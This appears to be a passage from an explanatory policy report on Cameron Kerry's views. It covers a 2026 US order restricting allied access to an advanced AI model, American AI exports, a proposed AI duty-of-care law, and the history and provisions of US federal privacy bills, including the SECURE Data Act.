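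A somewhat older model may be good enough for routine office work, but it is a poor substitute for finding security flaws before an attacker does. The EU had negotiated for weeks for access to Mythos, received an offer in early June and lost it days later. Managed interdependence could have kept ordinary services running, but it could not have replaced Mythos. A European model could have replaced it only if it were about as good, and the strongest models come from American companies. The order is therefore a better argument for a modest European fallback than for an expensive attempt to match the leaders.

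### Trust and American AI exports

Kerry published his critique on July 1, one day after the Commerce Department lifted the order, but it does not mention the reversal. He writes mainly as someone who wants the United States to sell more AI. The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 calls for spreading American systems worldwide, and an export program offers "full-stack" packages of hardware, data systems, models and security. Kerry argues that foreign governments won't buy these packages if Washington treats allies as adversaries. He compares the damage to the distrust that followed the Snowden leaks.

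As evidence, Kerry quotes Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's executive vice president for tech sovereignty, who called the cutoff "another wake-up call" for Europe. He also reports that some 46 countries are putting government money into about 135 sovereign AI projects. Those numbers show a large trend, but not that the order caused it, and Kerry cites no lost contracts. Still, his argument doesn't depend on how long the order lasted. It was reversed after 18 days, but customers now know that the US government can shut them out of a model overnight.

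One defense of the order is that it was a step toward common standards for reviewing powerful models, and the timing gives this some support. The administration had set up a voluntary testing scheme on June 2, and the limits on OpenAI's models suggest that it was not only interested in Anthropic. Officials at the G7 also discussed a "trusted partners" scheme for access to the most advanced AI. But the order based access on nationality rather than on whether a company or agency could handle the model safely. It also shut out foreign AI safety institutes, whose cooperation any common standard would need. Chatham House similarly objects that keeping allies out weakens the shared evidence governments would need in a crisis.

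Kerry wants the administration to return to its own diplomacy. In the Pax Silica declaration, 24 governments agreed to cooperate on secure AI supply chains, including "efforts to partner on strategic stacks." Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, offered in February to help other countries achieve strategic autonomy. Kerry sees both as consistent with managed interdependence. He also wants the administration to work more closely with the G7 and conduct joint safety reviews, including of the most advanced models, through the international network of safety institutes.

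The February report had also criticized the sales pitch. Kratsios has said the full-stack idea came from China's success in selling complete telecom systems, such as Huawei's. Tanner and colleagues reply that AI is much less interchangeable than telecom equipment and most countries neither need nor can absorb every layer. They recommend selling separate parts, adapted to local languages and needs, along with training. American companies do face Chinese competition. On Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, users had downloaded Chinese models 818 million times and American ones 601 million. Download counts favor open models, which Chinese companies release in larger numbers, so the counts don't measure sales.

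Kerry asks for diplomacy and a better domestic law, but he does not propose a binding promise of access, so his proposals would not stop a president from cutting off allies again.

### The AI law Kerry wants

In the same article, Kerry asks Congress to replace the administration's "haphazard lurches" with a law. It would begin by creating and funding a formal structure for reviewing foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which companies build other products. Anyone who develops or deploys an AI system that may materially affect people or society would have to take reasonable care, including risk assessments, monitoring and internal accountability. He also wants baseline transparency requirements and privacy protections. Without privacy, he writes, AI regulation would be "like a body without an immune system."

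Reasonable care, a familiar standard in American law, requires a company to act as a careful company would in the same situation, so what it requires can change as industry practice improves. The duty continues after a product goes on sale. The June 2 executive order does much less. It asks companies to voluntarily submit models for safety testing for 30 days before general release. The administration first considered 90 days but reportedly cut the period after lobbying.

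Companies and their allies object that mandatory rules would raise costs and slow development. The Trump administration has generally shared that view and fears losing ground to China. Kerry calls such fears "overblown" because many firms and business groups have already developed good practices for governing AI, and a law could treat those practices as the standard of care.

That reply works better for large companies, which already employ people to do these things, than for start-ups, which may not. The February report that Kerry co-wrote is more cautious. It says that Europe's many digital laws have raised costs and legal uncertainty, which some firms and policymakers think constrains innovation, and that compliance burdens may favor large incumbents. A general duty of care would probably require less paperwork than the EU AI Act, but a small company would find it harder to know in advance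 whether it had done enough. Kerry doesn't estimate the cost. He does cite polls by Gallup, Pew and Johns Hopkins in which large majorities of Americans worry about AI and support regulating it, but those polls are evidence only that people want a law, not of how much it would cost.

The article also does not say which agency would review models, which models it would review or what the penalties would be, all of which Congress would have to decide. A review law would not automatically prevent another order like the one in June, which was an export control. Congress would have to limit export-control powers separately, or require the government to use the results of a review before it restricts a model.

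Kerry has continued to work on testing, and Brookings' *Artificial Intelligence* page lists *How are countries evaluating AI models?*, which he published with four co-authors on October 16, 2026. He does not appear to have taken a public position on whether advanced AI could cause a catastrophe on the scale of human extinction, or whether governments should slow its development to prevent one. The February report mentions fears that terrorists or rogue states could use AI as a weapon, and calls for cooperation on misuse and cybersecurity. His July article justifies regulation mainly by the need for public trust and protection from harm. Kerry doesn't say whether his reviewers should have the power to stop a release, which they would need to prevent a catastrophe.

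## What federal privacy law does he want, and why has Congress not passed one?

Kerry wants privacy protections alongside any AI law, but Congress has not passed a general privacy law since he worked on the 2012 blueprint. He thinks the law should limit what companies do with personal data, regardless of what their customers have agreed to. To get strong limits, he would let federal law override many state privacy laws. He would also let people sue companies that harm them, but would restrict those lawsuits in ways that businesses might accept.

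### Limits instead of consent boxes

Kerry objects to privacy notices mainly because companies write them, and so largely decide for themselves how much data to collect. In *Bridging the gaps*, Kerry, Morris and colleagues (2020) argue that asking for consent doesn't solve this, because people face so many requests that their consent means little. They would prefer to do without consent, but they keep it for sensitive data such as medical information, partly because nearly every bill requires it. They would also cut the number of requests. For example, an app that uses someone's location to find the nearest coffee shop and then immediately discards the location wouldn't have to ask.

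Instead of relying on consent, they propose two duties for companies:

- **Loyalty.** A company could use personal data only as far as is reasonably necessary and proportionate, and for purposes a person could foresee from their relationship with the company. It would also have to explain its practices fairly. This builds on the 2012 principle of respect for context.
- **Care.** A company could not handle data in a way that foreseeably causes certain harms, including financial loss, highly offensive intrusions into private life and illegal discrimination.

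What counts as reasonable would depend on the company, so a corner pharmacy would have to do less than Google. Small businesses, for example, would owe both duties but would not have to appoint a privacy officer.

The authors acknowledge that some businesses would rather have a checklist and that some privacy advocates would see the flexibility as a loophole. They answer that regulators and courts can enforce the duties. Enforcement would take many more people, so they recommend adding at least 500 privacy staff at the FTC. Britain's privacy regulator already had more than 500 employees for a population one-fifth that of the US.

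### Four kinds of dispute

In 2019, Kerry sorted the disputes over a privacy law by how complicated they were and how much people disagreed. He returned to this classification seven years later, as Kerry (2026), in *Springtime in Washington means it’s time for another round*, assessed the latest bill. The 2020 report places the main issues as follows:

- **Implementation issues** are fairly simple, and most people agree on them. They include the rights to see, correct and delete one's data.
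- **Solvable issues** are more complicated, but there is broad agreement on the goal. Examples are data security and the powers of the FTC and the states.
- **Hard issues** are complicated and disputed. They include limits on data use and the fairness of algorithms.
- **Endgame issues** are well understood but bitterly disputed. These are preemption and the private right of action, which lets individuals sue a company that breaks the law.

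Congress has many existing laws to copy on both endgame issues. Kerry left these issues until last because they depend on the rest of the bill. For example, a state official can't sensibly decide whether to give up a state law without knowing what would replace it.

### The 2020 bargain

*Bridging the gaps* seeks a compromise between two Senate proposals from November 2019. Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, wanted to leave stronger state laws in force and allow lawsuits with few restrictions. Roger Wicker, a Republican, wanted to override almost all state privacy law and allow no private lawsuits. Companies feared class actions most. In 2019, one under the federal robocall law, which allows up to $500 per violation, ended in a $925 million award against a marketing company.

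Kerry and colleagues would have the federal law preempt, or override, "inconsistent" state laws on the collection, use, sharing and security of personal data, even those that gave people more protection. States would keep many other laws, including those on consumer protection, civil rights, data breach notices and student privacy. The FTC could settle disputes about which state laws survived. After eight years, states could again pass stronger privacy laws, as long as they said explicitly that they were adding to the federal one.

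The authors took the eight-year limit from a 1996 amendment to the credit reporting law. Companies lobbied to remove that limit, and the authors expected them to do so again. They thought the resulting debate would be useful because it would force Congress to check how well the law was working. But privacy advocates would give up state laws immediately in return for a promise that a later Congress could withdraw.

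The proposed right to sue depends on what the company did:

- For a breach of the duty of care, a person would have to show that the harm was reasonably foreseeable.
- For a breach of the duty of loyalty, or of the rules on consent, data security or civil rights, they would have to show that the company knew it was disregarding people's privacy or was reckless about it.
- For administrative failures, such as not carrying out a risk assessment, they would have to show that the violation was willful or repeated.

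Most successful plaintiffs would recover only their actual losses and legal costs. A court could award up to $1,000 a day for willful or repeated violations. Before suing, a person would generally have to ask the company to fix the problem and give it time to respond, except in urgent cases such as stalking. Class actions would face extra requirements borrowed from securities law. Plaintiffs could not add state claims to get around the limits.

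These restrictions answer many of the objections from business. They also mean some people with good cases would recover little, because a loss of privacy is hard to value in money. Paying their legal costs would help, but a lawyer would still have to think the case was worth bringing.

### Three attempts in Congress

The American Data Privacy and Protection Act (ADPPA) of 2022 came closest to this bargain. Wicker and the leaders of both parties on the House Energy and Commerce Committee agreed on it, and the committee approved it 53 to 2. It never reached the House floor. Kerry (2024), in *Is there hope for privacy legislation in this Congress?*, writes that Speaker Nancy Pelosi declined to bring it up because California's privacy agency and top officials, including Governor Gavin Newsom, asked her not to. The bill authorized the agency to enforce the federal law, but the agency's leaders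 argued that they would lack the authority to do so under state law.

Kerry recalls that some influential California representatives told him they would have defied Pelosi in a floor vote, which might have been enough to pass the bill in the House. But the bill would still have been in trouble in the Senate, because Cantwell, who chaired the responsible committee, had not joined the deal.

In March 2024, Kerry wrote that it had become hard to sustain any optimism. Less than two months later, a House subcommittee approved the American Privacy Rights Act (APRA), which Cantwell had negotiated with the Republican committee chair, Cathy McMorris Rodgers. Some Republicans objected to its civil rights provision, but when McMorris Rodgers removed the provision, many Democrats and advocacy groups withdrew their support. Senator Ted Cruz opposed allowing private lawsuits, and word spread that the House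 Republican leaders would not take up the bill. The bill failed before the full committee voted on it.

The third bill is the *SECURE Data Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). John Joyce and eight other House Republicans introduced it on April 21, 2026. They wrote it without Democrats and did not base it on the earlier bills.

| | ADPPA (2022) | APRA (2024) | SECURE Data Act (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
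| Preemption | Overrides many state privacy rules but keeps some | Overrides state privacy laws broadly, including some stronger ones | Overrides any state law that "relates to" its provisions |
| Private lawsuits | Yes, with limits | Yes, with limits | None |
| Civil rights | Bans discrimination in the use of personal data | Similar ban at first, later dropped | Bans uses that already violate federal discrimination law, but the FTC can't enforce the ban |
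| Data minimization | Only what a product or service needs, plus a list of permitted uses | Same approach | Only what is reasonably necessary for the purposes a company discloses |

### A recipe app and a list of other apps

The last row of the table makes a large practical difference. Suppose the maker of a recipe app wants to collect a list of the other apps on a user's phone. Advertisers might pay for the list, since it could show that someone is looking for a job or managing an illness, but the app doesn't need it to show recipes.

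Under the ADPPA or APRA, as Kerry summarizes them, the company probably could not collect the list. It would have to show that it needed the list to provide the service or that the collection fell under a permitted use, such as data security.

Under the SECURE Data Act, the answer is probably yes. The company could say in its privacy notice that it collects information about other apps to show ads that match users' interests. The list is relevant to that purpose, so the company could argue that it is also "reasonably necessary." Users could opt out of targeted advertising and the sale of their data, but they would have to know about the collection. If the list disclosed a health diagnosis or religious belief, the company would need consent first, though it might argue that having a diabetes app doesn't disclose a diagnosis.

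The law would not cover many recipe apps. It applies to companies that handle the data of more than 200,000 people a year and have at least $25 million in revenue. For companies that make at least a quarter of their money from selling personal data, the threshold is 100,000 people, with no minimum revenue.

*America needs a strong privacy law*, by EPIC, a privacy advocacy group in Washington, argues that this kind of rule encourages companies to list as many purposes as they can, as broadly as possible. It quotes Connecticut's attorney general, who called a similar rule in his state's law an "exploitable standard."

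### Kerry's verdict on the 2026 bill

Kerry describes the bill as close to the lowest common denominator of state privacy laws. He considers its reliance on pop-ups and check boxes "thin protection". He doubts that Democrats or civil rights groups will support it without a stronger civil rights provision. He treats it as an opening offer but thinks it makes a bargain harder to reach.

The preemption clause is a single sentence, with no list of state laws that survive and no expiry date. It resembles the clause in Wicker's 2019 draft, which Kerry and his co-authors had rejected because it would override state laws developed over decades. The new bill would also repeal the Video Privacy Protection Act, a federal law that lets people sue over the disclosure of what they watch. The bill would give companies much more than the 2020 report offered them, without giving consumers a right to sue in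 return.

Two parts of the bill interest Kerry personally. One revives the industry codes of conduct from the 2012 blueprint. A group of companies could propose a code, and an independent organization would check that members followed it. If the secretary of commerce approved the code, a court would presume that a company following it complied with the law, unless the FTC or a state attorney general proved otherwise.

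The 2012 plan and the two earlier bills would have had the FTC approve codes. Kerry points out that the Commerce Department regulates little outside export controls and fisheries, but he doesn't say whether he thinks the change is a mistake. One reason to worry is that a weak code could last a long time. The Commerce secretary would have to consult the FTC before approving a code, but could withdraw approval only with "clear and convincing evidence" that the code was inadequate, and only after giving its sponsors 180 days to propose a fix.

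The other part gives the secretary explicit authority to make agreements with foreign governments on data transfers. Commerce has long negotiated such arrangements with the EU. The new authority would give that work a stronger legal basis, but it would not resolve European objections over surveillance and redress.

### One national standard or stronger state laws?

Supporters of the bill told a House subcommittee on June 3 that 22 states had their own privacy laws, according to IANS's *US privacy bill triggers clash over AI and data* (2026). Ashli Watts of the Kentucky Chamber of Commerce said small businesses were struggling with the differences between those laws. Brett Guthrie, the Republican who chairs the full committee, argued that the country was competing with China to innovate, not with Europe to regulate. Reason Foundation's *The SECURE Data Act presents a uniform federal framework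 for digital privacy* (2026) adds that protection is uneven from state to state.

That unevenness is the best argument for passing a law now. It would give people in the other 28 states the right to see, correct and delete their data and to opt out of its sale, at least with larger companies. Their own legislatures could take a long time to grant these rights. Kerry and colleagues noted in 2020 that it took more than 15 years for all 50 states to adopt even basic laws on data breach notices.

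The case for leaving stronger state laws in place is that residents of some states would otherwise lose protections they already have. EPIC's deputy director, Caitriona Fitzgerald, told the subcommittee that passing the bill would be worse than passing no federal privacy law, according to EPIC (2026). States can also fix their mistakes faster than Congress can. Connecticut's attorney general criticized the state's disclosure-based rule in a 2024 report, and Kerry now counts Connecticut among the states with a stricter limit. The federal bill would return Connecticut residents to something like the old rule, and the state legislature could not restore the stricter limit.

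A federal minimum would avoid that loss, since states could add to it, but companies would still face different rules in different states. Kerry and his co-authors rejected this option in 2020 because they thought it would defeat the purpose of a national standard. Kerry would let a federal law override stronger state laws only if it provided strong protection itself. Phil Weiser, Colorado's Democratic attorney general, took a similar position and was willing to support a preemptive law that protected people at least as well as Colorado's, but the 2026 bill falls well short of that.

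### Automated decisions and AI training data

The SECURE Data Act would let people opt out of some automated decisions. A company would have to tell them beforehand that it was using an automated system and how to opt out. But the rule would cover only decisions to deny someone health care, rental housing or a job opportunity, and only those made with "no human review, involvement, oversight, or intervention." A company that had an employee glance at each rejection could argue that the rule did not apply.

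The 2020 report proposed going much further. Companies with large amounts of data would have to assess an algorithm's likely effects before using it for decisions that significantly affect people, then audit the results every year. If a system treated protected groups differently, the company would have to show that its data processing was independent of characteristics such as race and served a legitimate purpose, and that no less discriminatory method was reasonably available. The report put this burden on companies because outsiders can rarely find out how such a system works. The ADPPA's civil rights provision also covered discrimination by algorithms that use personal data.

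None of the SECURE Data Act's provisions deals specifically with AI training, but the bill would not restrict a company's ability to collect, use or keep personal data for "internal research to develop, improve, or repair a product, service, or technology." An AI developer could argue that training a model on its customers' conversations is such research. The bill also excludes publicly available information from its definition of personal data, so it would do little to stop a developer from training on public posts.

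Under the ADPPA and APRA, whether a company could train AI on its customers' data would have depended on whether the training was necessary for the service or fell under one of the permitted uses. Under the 2020 report's test, it would depend on whether a customer could foresee that use. People might expect a map service to use their trips to improve its traffic estimates, but probably not to train a general-purpose chatbot. The distinction is sensible, although companies and regulators would disagree about many cases in between.

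### The bill after the election

The SECURE Data Act made little visible progress after its June hearing. LegiScan's *SECURE Data Act* (2026) listed it that month as referred to two House committees, with no amendments. In *Federal privacy law highly unlikely in 2026*, Quinlan (2026) quotes Cobun Zweifel-Keegan of the privacy association IAPP, who called the chances of a comprehensive law that year "vanishingly small." Congress had few working days left and other priorities, including catastrophic AI risk, and no bipartisan privacy bill had momentum.

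In April, Kerry saw one possible opening in the session between the November election and the new Congress in January. If Republicans were about to lose control of a chamber, they might compromise, and so might Democrats facing two more years of a presidential veto. He doubted it, because similar incentives had failed to get the 2022 and 2024 bills passed. By early December, there was no sign of a committee vote or a bipartisan replacement, so his doubts looked justified, though the session had not ended. If the bill does not pass before the new Congress begins on January 3, 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.
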